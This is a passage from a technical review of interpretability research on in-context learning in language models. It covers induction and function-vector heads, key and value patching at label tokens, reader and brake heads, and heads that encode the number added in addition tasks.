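$$S_{\mathrm{I}}(a) = \sum_{i} \alpha(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

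and divides it by the head's total attention, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types of head in 12 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. The models have 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and all are now several generations old. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads on one score did not overlap with the top 2% on the other, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The scores are still correlated, since in most models the top heads on one score were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

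Because of this correlation, ablating many induction heads also removes heads with high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations in two ways, first ignoring the overlap and then sparing the top 2% of heads of the other type. They measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks they had not used to select the heads.

In the first version, ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but ablating induction heads also reduced it more than ablating random heads did. In the second, ablating induction heads had about the same effect as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters, while ablating function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The two types mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

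Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about induction heads, mostly because they measured in-context learning more broadly, by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th and the 50th token of a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used the same measure, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models.

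They also tracked heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations. Induction may help a head learn a better mechanism that then replaces it, though some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Or these heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. But this doesn't easily explain why ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance so much.

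How the heads are selected partly determines the ablation results, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear that heads carry task information through the values they copy.

The function-vector score uses a head's average output, which hides how that output varies with the test input. A pure matching head will score close to zero even if the model relies on it heavily, while averaging does not affect a head that gives the same output for every test input. Selecting heads by this score therefore favours the content account.

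The induction score has the opposite bias, towards the matching account, because it measures where a head attends and not what it copies. It is also computed on random tokens, which contain no task for a content head to carry. Selecting heads because they attend to the labels of similar demonstrations, as Gao and Gao do for one of their groups, favours the matching account too. Heads chosen this way will always show matching in their attention patterns, so only interventions can show whether the model uses it.

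A low induction score doesn't rule out matching, since a head can match on a sentence's class without matching on repeated tokens. Gao and Gao found that ablating the heads with the highest induction scores in Llama-3.2-3B raised the margin by about a nat, even though other heads in that model retrieve labels by matching classes.

These biases make some results more convincing than others. Wang and colleagues traced most of the benefit of contextualization to queries and keys, even though selecting heads by their function-vector scores made that result less likely.

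One can also select heads by the effect of the patch under study. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* does this in Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers patched each of the model's 1,152 heads in turn on 200 pairs of prompts, used another 100 pairs to choose how many heads to keep, and reported results on 500 new pairs. Patching the queries of 32 heads chosen this way redirected the model to a different part of the image in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for an earlier set of 100 heads chosen by where they attend. The difference was larger for patches to the values, 93.7% against 50.0%.

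For an earlier step of the same task, the researchers searched separately with query, key and output patches. The searches selected 8, 8 and 16 heads respectively, but these overlapped, leaving only 18 distinct heads. Such overlap is good evidence that the choice of score has not determined the result.

### One position or many

The next choice is where to patch. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied this in Llama-3.2-3B with eight tasks and five demonstrations per prompt. They averaged the residual stream at a given position over ten prompts for one task and wrote the average into a prompt for another task. They counted a transfer when the model then gave the answer the first task requires.

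Patching only the last token of the final demonstration didn't transfer the task at any of the 28 layers. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from the activation at that position with 100% accuracy from layer 4 onwards. Replacing the activation with zeros or random numbers at a middle layer didn't reduce the model's accuracy, so the model didn't need that copy of the task information.

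Patching many positions at once worked much better for some pairs of tasks. In the best-studied pair, patching moves the task of writing a word in capitals into a prompt whose demonstrations repeat the word.

| Positions patched at layer 8 | Transfer |
|---|---|
| All tokens in the demonstrations | 96% |
| Answer tokens only | 94% |
| Input tokens only | 0% |

Cheng and Zhang then varied the number of answer tokens they patched, averaging over three pairs of tasks that transfer well. Patching up to seven tokens gave at most 1% transfer, ten gave 10%, and all of them (about 19) gave 90%. Transfer also depended on the layer, falling for the capitals task from 96% at layer 8 to 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16.

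The 96% is far above the average of 16.7% across all 56 pairs of tasks, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Just adding a full stop to the capitalised answers prevented transfer to an otherwise identical task. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the answer tokens hold a template for the form of the output rather than an abstract description of the task. In one of their controls, however, shuffling the saved activations among the positions still gave 55% transfer on the capitals pair, so much of the effect doesn't depend on which activation goes where.

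The title of their paper is also broader than the result. The single positions they tested were the last demonstration token, a separator and the first token of the test input. They did not test the answer position, where Hendel and colleagues had transferred tasks by patching a single residual stream. The two findings are compatible if the information is spread over many label tokens until heads collect it at the answer position.

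Tests of the two routes should patch the label tokens of all the demonstrations together. If only one is patched, the original task can still be inferred from the others, so a null result is weak evidence about either route. But patching the residual stream at layer 8 changes both the keys and the values in every later layer, so Cheng and Zhang's experiments show where the information is but not how later heads use it.

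Null results also need a positive control to show that the method can detect an effect. Quirke used the same kind of intervention to recover known function vectors in prompts that left the task open. Overriding a prompt that already specifies a task is harder. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, Quirke found a compact state that could do this in only one of three training runs. So a failure to override one task with another is weaker evidence than a failure to supply a task that the prompt leaves open.

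### Patches that give misleading results

Some patches succeed whatever the model has learned. Gao and Gao exchanged the labels in a prompt, saved the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer, and patched them all into the original prompt. In Qwen3-4B, this moved the margin by 7.18 nats, exactly as much as running the exchanged prompt would. They prove that the two must match, so the result is not evidence that the label tokens carry the task information.

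The proof goes layer by layer. Every position other than the label tokens holds the same token in both prompts, so its residual stream starts out the same. In the first layer, each of these positions therefore computes the same query as in the exchanged prompt. It also reads the same keys and values, because those at the label tokens come from the exchanged prompt and the rest were already the same. Its attention and MLP outputs are then the same, so the residual streams still match at the start of the second layer. The argument repeats for each later layer, up to the answer.

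The proof doesn't depend on training, so researchers can check it by running the same patch on a transformer with random weights. If the patch reproduces the other prompt's output there too, it only confirms that the code works. Patches become informative when they cover only some layers, only the keys, or only the values. The proof also doesn't apply when the prompts differ in a sentence and the researcher patches the label token after it. Wang and colleagues limit their patches differently, replacing only the keys and values that the answer position attends to, while all other positions use the originals.

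A key patch can also shift attention because keys from another prompt fit the current query badly. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues hold the query fixed and patch in both directions, giving ambiguous demonstrations the keys of clear ones and clear demonstrations the keys of ambiguous ones. Bad fit would reduce attention to the patched demonstrations in both cases. If the keys mark which demonstrations are informative, the patched demonstrations should gain attention when they receive keys from clear ones and lose it when they receive keys from ambiguous ones.

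When heads share keys and values, a patch meant for one head can also change the others in its group. Comparing the other heads' attention weights and outputs before and after the patch will show whether this happened. For values, one can avoid the problem by correcting a single head's output directly. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* does this by adding only the content-route term, $\sum_j \alpha_j\,\Delta u_j$, summed over the patched positions. Otherwise, it's more accurate to treat the whole group as the unit of the experiment, as Gao and Gao do when they patch the 72 key-value groups in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B.

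When one head's output feeds into a later head's queries, copied content can look like query-key matching. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, 16 "relay heads" copy the location of the relevant part of the image to the answer position through their values, and later heads use it in their queries. Patching those queries changes the answer, but it doesn't show that the later heads computed the location themselves. A useful control is to patch the earlier step while holding the later queries at their original values. In the paper, this returned the model to its original answer in 98.4% of cases, which showed that the information passed through those queries.

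When heads are redundant, ablating them one at a time can make each look unimportant. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found no label-reading head whose ablation alone lowered performance by more than 0.09 nats. Ablating twenty of these heads together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by only 0.02 nats.

The check is therefore to ablate or patch the heads as a group and compare the effect with that of random groups of the same size from the same layers. It should use new prompts, because some heads in a ranking of hundreds will always place near the top by chance. Adding up single-head effects can greatly underestimate the effect of the group. On prompts with rare-word labels, the separate effects of the heads in layers 22 and 23 that Gao and Gao had not assigned a role added up to a loss of 0.01 nats, but removing those heads together caused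 a loss of 0.36 nats.

The value that replaces an ablated output can matter just as much. Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had identified were sufficient by keeping 67 of them at the answer position and replacing the output of every other head there, first with that head's average output over ordinary text. The table gives the resulting margins in nats for two kinds of label.

| Heads kept at the answer position | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
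|---|---|---|
| All | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| The 67 identified heads | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| A random set of the same size | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| None | −0.82 | −0.81 |

The identified heads did badly in this test because the replacements were too far from the heads' usual outputs on few-shot prompts. They pushed the residual stream into a state unlike any the later layers had received before, so no set of heads could have done well. The runs with random heads and with no heads show this problem. Without them, the result would look like strong evidence against the circuit.

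Gao and Gao then took the replacement outputs from other few-shot prompts, but made a subtler mistake in choosing them. Their data set stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and they used the next prompt in the list. With invented labels, the next prompt often had the same sentences under another pair of labels, so the replacements carried information about the right answer. With meaningful labels, it could have the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the replacements carried the opposite rule.

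Matching the replacements on the label pair changed the result for symbol labels in Qwen3-4B from 0.49 nats above the intact model to 0.28 below it. The matched result was for a slightly larger set of 79 heads, but the fall was still smaller than the 0.65 nats for random heads. With rare-word labels, the fall was 0.47 nats, against 0.98 for random heads. When replacing only keys or only values, the source prompts should also match the target in everything, including their labels, except the property under test.

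## Swapping keys and values at the label tokens

Researchers have come closest to separating the roles of keys and values in one task, classifying sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". The model can only get these labels by copying them from a demonstration, so researchers need to explain why it copies one label rather than the other.

### The hypothesis and its first evidence

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, proposed that query-key matching determines which label the model chooses. They started from a single prompt in GPT-2 large, "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:", where "bar" labels feelings and "foo" labels numbers. In one important head, they projected the keys and values at the label tokens directly onto the model's vocabulary and looked at the highest-scoring words. The value at the first "bar" gave "BAR",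 "Barron" and "Barrett", while the key at the same token gave "kisses", "love" and "charms". At the last "foo", the value gave "foo" and the key gave "two", "three" and "twelve". The keys seemed to represent the demonstration's input, and the values its label.

They then tested Llama-7B and GPT-J on five sets of real sentences, including financial news and product reviews, with two demonstrations per label. To find the important heads, they zeroed each head's parameters in turn and also measured how much each head directly raised the probability of the predicted label. In each model, six heads that support "foo" and six that support "bar" ranked near the top on both measures. Removing the six heads that support the right answer reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, averaged over both models and both labels.

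When Yu and Ananiadou removed the "foo" heads from Llama-7B, accuracy fell from 86% to almost zero on prompts whose answer is "foo" and rose from 89% to 99% on prompts whose answer is "bar". Both changes occurred because the model, without those heads, answered "bar" nearly every time. This shows that the heads supply the labels, but not that they choose between them.

Yu and Ananiadou measured the heads' attention to each label and the information in the value vectors there. The table gives averages for prompts whose right answer is "foo". A positive value score means that the value vector favours "foo" over "bar".

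| Heads | Attention on "foo" | Attention on "bar" | Value score at "foo" | Value score at "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, "foo" heads | 0.742 | 0.047 | 0.613 | −0.574 |
| Llama-7B, "bar" heads | 0.369 | 0.195 | −0.075 | −0.658 |
| GPT-J, "foo" heads | 0.540 | 0.037 | 0.958 | 0.099 |
| GPT-J, "bar" heads | 0.219 | 0.203 | −0.253 | −1.656 |

The "foo" heads attend overwhelmingly to "foo". The "bar" heads of GPT-J divide their attention almost evenly between "foo" and "bar", but they favour "bar" because their values at "bar" are much stronger. Yu and Ananiadou therefore say that values play the larger role in the "bar" heads of both models.

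Yu and Ananiadou then swapped the two labels throughout each prompt, which made "bar" the right answer. In the "foo" heads, attention on "foo" fell by 22% in Llama-7B and 43% in GPT-J. In the "bar" heads, attention on "bar" rose by 91% and 86%. The values changed less, and mostly in a direction that would have made the new answer less likely. They concluded that the answer changed mainly because attention changed.

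Exchanging the labels also moves them. In these prompts, "foo" follows the last two demonstrations before the exchange and the first two after it. A head whose attention to each position is the same in both prompts will therefore show a change in its attention on "foo", even though only the values have changed. The "bar" heads in Llama-7B are close to this case. If we apply the reported percentages to the averages in the table, their attention on the last two label tokens goes from 0.369 to about 0.373, and their attention on the first two from 0.195 to about 0.205. The 91% rise in their attention on "bar" comes almost entirely from "bar" moving to positions that already received more attention.

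The "foo" heads behave differently. In Llama-7B, they still put about 0.58 of their attention on "foo" after the exchange, when it was the wrong answer, so they seem to match largely on the word itself.

The matching demonstrations were also always the last two in the prompt, so a head that attends more to recent labels would look like one that compares classes. When Yu and Ananiadou put the matching demonstrations first, attention on them fell, and removing the effect of position from the important heads reduced the variation in accuracy between orders by 17%. But they never changed a head's attention while keeping its values, or the reverse, so they could not tell which of the two determined the predicted label.

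### Two kinds of information in one token

The hypothesis holds only if earlier layers bring information about each sentence to its label token. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, examined this step in Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to read a sentence's class from the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:". The same classifier worked on the label token, even when they replaced the label with a wrong one. Another classifier could identify the label from that token, so the token holds information about both the sentence's class and the label.

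They also cut connections in Llama 3 8B, which got 68.6% right with four demonstrations. Preventing the answer position from attending to the label tokens lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, while removing the demonstrations lowered it by 17.9. Preventing each label token from attending to the token just before it lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, perhaps because label tokens can also receive class information from the words of the sentence. Cutting random connections had almost no effect. These cuts confirm the path, but they remove keys and values together, as do those of Bakalova and colleagues.

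### Exchanging labels and changing classes

Gao and Gao separated keys from values by changing the prompt in two ways. To see why both are needed, we can write the residual stream at label token $j$ as

$$x_j = \ell_j + c_j + \text{other information}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the identity of the label and $c_j$ is the class of the sentence before it. A head computes both its key $W_K x_j$ and its value $W_V x_j$ from this sum, and the two matrices can pick out different parts of it. Exchanging "foo" and "bar" changes $\ell_j$. Putting a sentence of the other class before the same label changes $c_j$.

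Under the matching account, the keys hold the class and the values hold the label, so exchanging the labels should take effect through the values, and changing the class should take effect through the keys. Under the content account, both changes should take effect through the values. Only the class change therefore distinguishes the two accounts.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. A negative number means the margin moved towards the other label. "Reader heads" are upper-layer heads that, from the answer position, attend more to label tokens whose class matches the test input.

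| Difference between the prompts | What Gao and Gao replaced | Change in margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | Whole prompt | −7.18 |
| Labels exchanged | Values of eight reader heads | −2.16 |
| Labels exchanged | Keys of the same heads | +0.56 |
| Class changed | Whole prompt | −2.87 |
| Class changed | Keys and values at label tokens, layers 21–29 | −2.35 |
| Class changed | Keys of eight reader heads | −0.55 |
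| Class changed | Values of the same heads | +0.10 |
| Other sentence of the same class | Whole prompt | +0.08 |

When the labels were exchanged, values in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect. Of the 72 key-value groups in those layers, one accounted for about a quarter of the effect and three for about half.

For the class change, Gao and Gao describe the 2.35 nats in their text as an effect of the keys, but their results table lists that patch as replacing keys and values together. The patch shows that 82% of the effect passes through the label tokens in these layers. The evidence for keys in particular comes from the eight reader heads, where replacing the keys moved the margin by 0.55 nats in the expected direction and replacing the values moved it by 0.10 nats in the opposite direction.

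This is strong evidence against the content account for those eight heads. If their values carried information about which class goes with which label, replacing them with values from the prompt with changed classes should have moved the answer towards the other label. The way Gao and Gao chose the heads can't easily explain the result, since it didn't exclude heads whose values also carry the class.

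The split covers only part of the behaviour, since the eight heads' keys account for about a fifth of the 2.87 nats. Other heads in the same layers could use the class through their values, and a patch that replaces both keys and values would not reveal this.

Gao and Gao report that the same division between keys and values holds in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but they give separate figures for keys and values only in Qwen3-4B. Exchanging the labels moved the margin by 5.55 nats in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama. Patching the label tokens' keys and values in layers 21 to 29 of SmolLM3 produced 2.94 of the 5.55 nats. Changing the class moved the margin much less, by 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama, so there is little effect to divide between keys and values.

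### How the class reaches the label token

Gao and Gao use "writers" to mean the middle-layer heads that copy a sentence's class into its label token. A writer moves the class through its values, and a reader in a later layer then uses the class in its keys.

In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao found the depth at which this happens by patching in the label tokens' keys and values from the prompt with changed classes, one band of layers at a time. The two middle bands each moved the margin by 0.15 nats, while the earliest band moved it by 0.02 and the latest by 0.04. The two middle effects add up to 0.30 nats, more than the 0.23 nats of the whole change, so the bands must carry some of the same information.

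They also tried to supply the class themselves by adding a direction to SmolLM3's residual stream at the label tokens and at the answer position. They obtained this direction, which separates the two classes, from the model's activations. They used prompts whose classes the model doesn't normally learn from demonstrations.

| Where they added the class at the label tokens | Normal total amount | Double amount |
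|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 only | +0.37 nats | +0.20 nats |
| Spread over layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 | +0.56 nats | +0.69 nats |

Adding the same total amount worked better when it was spread over several layers, and doubling the total helped only when it was spread out. Gao and Gao think this is because each layer transforms the output of earlier layers, so a large addition at a single layer misses some of that processing. If so, the writer heads would be a case of contextualization, but the experiment doesn't identify the individual heads.

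Information about some classes never reaches the label tokens. The models did not learn to sort words by whether their length was even or odd, by their third letter, or by rules about digits, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Gao and Gao found no linear representation of the class at the arrow after the input for any of these tasks. When they added a class direction by hand to prompts for the even-or-odd task, both at the matching label tokens and at the answer position, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it in only one of the two places had almost no effect, as we would expect if the heads compare a query with a key.

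The researchers supplied the class of the test input and marked the labels that matched it, so the model only had to compare the two and copy. The 71% therefore doesn't show that the model learned the rule. The experiment does show that the reading stage can use a class that earlier layers failed to provide. It also suggests that what these models can learn from demonstrations in this kind of task depends on what they already represent about the inputs, although Gao and Gao describe that link as a correlation.

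### Why so many heads read the labels

Gao and Gao count about ninety readers in Qwen3-4B. Their ablations showed that these heads matter as a group but hardly at all individually. Most have only a weak preference for the matching class. Their attention scores favour it by 0.2 to 0.4 nats, so a matching label token gets 1.2 to 1.5 times the attention of a non-matching one. With equal numbers of each label, 55–60% of such a head's attention to labels goes to the right one, and its output contains a good deal of both.

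This may explain a result that seems to contradict the matching account. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) scored heads on how much their output points towards the possible labels in general, and separately on how far it favours the right label over the others. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10% of induction heads fell in about the top 20% on the general score but only in the top 50% on the score for the right label. The heads that most favoured the right label attended more to the test input than to the labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mainly indicate which labels are possible.

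A reader with a 57% preference would look the same on these scores, since it strongly promotes both labels and only slightly favours one. Together, dozens of such heads can still produce a clear answer. Yang and colleagues also score each head by its direct contribution to the output, but most of the readers' effect in Qwen3-4B passes through later layers. And with labels such as "positive" and "negative", the test input alone suggests an answer. Their interpretation may still be right for the heads they studied. Cho and colleagues also found that more than half of the heads attending strongly to label tokens did not favour the correct ones.

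Gao and Gao instead attribute the large number of readers to the limited strength of a single head's output. If no head can add more than $\beta$ nats directly to the margin, a margin of $M$ needs at least $M/\beta$ heads. They found no head in Qwen3-4B that added more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Reversing the answer needs at least four, because a head can go from adding 0.2 nats to subtracting 0.2. In practice, 14 heads accounted for half of the change in the answer and 46 for 80%.

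They also set the weights of a small three-layer transformer by hand so that it contained writers and readers, and limited each reader's output. The margin grew from 0.16 nats with one reader to 0.49 with three, 1.25 with eight and 2.53 with twenty. The margin fell to zero when they disabled the writers. This shows that the proposed parts are enough to do the task, but not that a trained model has to use them.

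The limit on output doesn't fully explain the readers, because it applies only to what a head adds directly, and readers add little that way. In Qwen3-4B, layers 21 to 29, which contain most of the readers, directly supplied 0.14 nats of a 0.68-nat margin, while the last six layers supplied 0.66. Heads in those last layers pick up the labels that the readers have collected and pass them to the output. A reader's effect through later layers could in principle be much larger than its direct effect.

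Two more tests went against the simplest version of the explanation. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last layers would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16, with an interval that included zero. They then removed 17 of 20 readers and amplified the other three. On rare-word labels, removing the 17 caused a drop of 0.89 nats, and multiplying the other three heads' output by four recovered only about half of that. Multiplying it by eight made the model worse. The missing heads had contributed something that the others lacked, and Gao and Gao leave open why training spreads the work across heads this way.

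Other heads counteract the readers. Gao and Gao identified 24 such heads in Qwen3-4B and called them brakes, because they lower the probability of a label the model has just seen. Removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, while removing random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22. The brakes compensate for the preference for recent labels that complicates Yu and Ananiadou's measurements. Without them, the model tends to give whichever label came last. Readers favour the last label token over the first by 0.5 to 0.85 nats, which is more than their typical preference for the right class. Gao and Gao's prompts mix the order of the classes, so recency alone could not produce their results.

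### A formula for attention on matching labels

If readers choose labels by comparing queries with keys, the attention they give to matching labels should follow from the softmax. Suppose a prompt has $N$ label tokens, of which $n$ match the class of the test input. Adding the same number to every attention score doesn't change the weights, so we can set the score of the non-matching labels to zero. Each of them then contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator. If each matching label has score $L$, the attention sink has score $L_{\text{sink}}$, and all other positions together contribute $n_{\text{rest}}$, the total attention on matching labels is

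$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + n_{\text{rest}} + e^{L_{\text{sink}}}}$$

The last two terms appear only as a sum, so each head has two constants to estimate. The first, $e^L$, measures how much more the head attends to matching labels than to other labels. The second, $C = n_{\text{rest}} + e^{L_{\text{sink}}}$, measures how much attention goes elsewhere. For a head with $e^L = 10$ and $C = 20$, the formula gives the following.

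| Demonstrations | Classes | Matching labels | Attention on matching labels | Attention on the sink and other positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 60/86 = 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 40/68 = 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 20/50 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 18 | 2 | 9 | 90/119 = 0.76 | 0.17 |

Such a head would be unusually selective. The most selective reader heads that Gao and Gao measured put 60% to 80% of their attention on matching labels when there were two classes, and about 45% when there were six.

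Each head's constants were estimated from prompts with twelve demonstrations and two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. This is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because each head's constants were fitted to only four measurements. Many of the heads also put just a few hundredths of their attention on matching labels, so even predicting zero for them would have been within 0.1.

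A better test is to keep the constants and change the prompt. With one label token per class, the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. With eighteen demonstrations, the formula failed, with median errors of 0.15 and 0.13 against the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set. It predicted too much attention on matching labels for more than 90% of heads.

The attention patterns show what went wrong. In the example, going from twelve to eighteen demonstrations should reduce the share of the sink and other positions from 0.23 to 0.17. But the most selective readers in Qwen kept 0.34 to 0.36 of their attention on the sink at both lengths, regardless of the number of matching labels. Their total attention on matching labels hardly changed either. One head gave a total of 0.18 to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, so each label received less. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why these totals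 stay fixed.

The failure concerns how much attention a reader gives to matching labels, not its preference for them. Still, it means that scores depend on the rest of the prompt more than the formula assumes. One known influence is a signal for repeated labels, which lowers the sink's score and so allows the readers to attend to the labels at all.

### Smaller and larger models

Gao and Gao repeated part of their analysis in Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the heads in the upper layers one at a time and counted how many removals reliably lowered the margin. They also split the margin on meaningful labels into its two parts at each size, as they had for Qwen3-4B.

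| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Heads whose removal lowers the margin | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Sum of their separate effects (nats) | −2.08 | −2.60 | −4.69 | −5.94 |
| Part that follows the demonstrations (nats) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows the words' meaning (nats) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin with exchanged labels (nats) | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

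When the demonstrations contradict the meaning of the labels, the smallest model favors neither, and the largest clearly follows the demonstrations. Both influences grow with model size, but the demonstrations' influence grows faster. Heads that suppress the words' meaning also become stronger, from a summed effect of 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. Gao and Gao conclude that larger models follow swapped labels because the balance between existing parts shifts, rather than because a new part appears. They had also expected the summed effect of the brakes as a whole to grow at every step, but it fell from 3.8 nats at 4 billion parameters to 3.3 at 8 billion.

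These results are weaker evidence about keys and values than the earlier ones. Gao and Gao count any head whose removal lowers the margin as a reader, whether or not it attends to matching labels, so a head that helped by pooling descriptions of the task would be included. They also did not repeat the separate key and value patches at other sizes.

Small size may also be a real limit. In OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released versions from throughout training, the one-billion-parameter model never learned to pick the right label when every label in the prompt appeared only once. The seven-billion-parameter model could do this after 630 billion tokens of training. Both models could already copy a repeated label in the earliest versions tested, well before the larger model could choose labels by class.

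To study instruction tuning, Gao and Gao used the 189 heads they had identified in Qwen3-4B. This set was larger than in their first analysis because meaningful labels rely on many more heads than invented ones. A search of the last layers added 37 heads, though they had predicted at most ten. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, keeping only the 189 heads active at the answer position preserved 79% of the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, while a random set of the same size preserved none. Both parts of the margin were about two and a half times as large as in the base model, and the ratio between them was nearly the same.

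The same heads therefore still matter after tuning, but ablation doesn't show whether they work through query-key matching or through the values they copy. Quirke gives a reason for caution, finding that in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, none of the attention-head states that passed through the full set of controls cleanly transferred a computation to another prompt, even where removing the heads had hurt performance.

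Further training also changed the balance in a way Gao and Gao had not foreseen. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on prompts with many demonstrations. They expected the brakes to strengthen, because a preference for recent labels lowers accuracy more on such prompts. The brakes stayed about as strong as in a model trained on prompts with few demonstrations, while the damage from removing the readers roughly tripled in both models.

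### Why sorting may be a special case

For sorting under invented labels, the best evidence suggests that the keys carry a demonstration's class and the values carry its label. Gao and Gao limit their account to short sentences, two classes, one-token labels and at most twelve demonstrations, in base models with three to four billion parameters. Their account also covers choosing between functions, but the experiments that patch keys and values separately all use sorting tasks.

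Sorting inputs into classes differs from other tasks in ways that favour query-key matching. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared it with naming capital cities in LLaMA-7B. In the sorting task, strings of up to five letters have the label 0 and longer ones have the label 1. One demonstration raised accuracy on capitals from zero to 70%, because the model has already learned the capitals and the demonstration only has to show which task to do. Sorting needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80%.

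Zheng and colleagues then patched a task vector from the answer position into a prompt without useful demonstrations. For capitals, this worked as well as real demonstrations when the original prompt had at least three demonstrations. For sorting, it left the model near chance. Patching the label tokens into a prompt with random labels did better. On strings of only two letters, the model scored 78% with ordinary demonstrations, 57% with the answer-position patch and 66% with the label-token patch. But for sorting digits, an answer-position vector averaged over many prompts reached 62%, slightly above the 60% for label tokens.

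Query-key matching explains the failure at the answer position. After the heads compare the test input with the demonstrations, the information they copy to that position is mostly the label for that one input. That label will be right about half the time for a different input, whereas a vector that encodes "name the capital" is useful for any country.

The keys that Gao and Gao found would help little with naming capitals. Every demonstration in that task has a country as its input, so all the label tokens would carry the same class, and a head that matched on it would attend to them equally. Copying would not give the answer either, because the right capital is usually not in the prompt. The information that the task is to name a capital must come from somewhere else, possibly from the values that such a head pools. Zheng and colleagues found that patching the label tokens improved performance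 on capitals too, in earlier layers than patching the answer position. This result is consistent with each demonstration's label token holding information about the task before later heads gather it. But the patch replaced the whole residual stream at those tokens, so it changed the keys and the values together.

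## Measuring how much of the task the copied values hold

Arithmetic tests whether the values describe the task more cleanly than naming capitals does. In the prompt "12 → 29, 40 → 57, 45 →", every answer is 17 more than its input, so the model should answer 62. It can't copy 62 from the prompt, and information that the answer is a number wouldn't help much, since that is true whatever amount is added. To produce 62, the model needs information about the 17 at the answer position.

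*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied thirty addition tasks in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each adds a fixed number $k$, from 1 to 30, to inputs from 1 to 100. With five demonstrations the model gets 87% of the answers right.

### Finding the heads that supply k

Hu and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs could stand in for the demonstrations, as a function vector does. For each of the model's 1,024 heads and each $k$, they averaged the head's output at the answer position over 100 prompts. Calling this average $\bar o_h(k)$, they added

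$$v(k) = \sum_h c_h\, \bar o_h(k)$$

to the residual stream of a prompt without demonstrations, and trained the coefficients $c_h$, each between 0 and 1, to make the model answer correctly. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushed most of them to zero. On five values of $k$ that they had kept out of the training, the vector gave 87% accuracy, against 92% with real demonstrations.

Thirty-three heads kept a coefficient above 0.2. Simply adding up their average outputs gave 85%. The 33 heads with the highest function-vector scores, by Todd and colleagues' method, gave only 31%, and the two sets shared 13 heads. That method tests one head at a time, and a single head's output is probably too weak to change the answer here.

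Hu and colleagues tested which of the 33 heads carry $k$ by replacing a head's average for one value of $k$ with its average over all thirty values. This keeps whatever the head contributes to every addition task and removes what is specific to $k$. Accuracy stayed at 79% when only three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, kept their specific averages. Hu and colleagues suspect that many of the other heads supply information about format, such as that the answer should be a number.

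The three heads also matter in ordinary prompts. Removing their information about $k$ from prompts with five demonstrations lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%, while doing the same to random sets of three from the other thirty heads left accuracy at 86% or more in 19 of 20 cases. But 43% is far above guessing, so other heads must either already carry some information about $k$ or compensate when it is removed from these three. All these tests use whole head outputs, so they show which heads carry the information but not whether it comes from the attention weights or the values.

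### One value of k in six dimensions

Each head's output has 128 dimensions before the output matrix is applied. To see how many of them encode $k$, Hu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each head's thirty average outputs vary most. Six directions accounted for 97% of the variation. When they discarded everything outside these six directions in all three heads, accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%.

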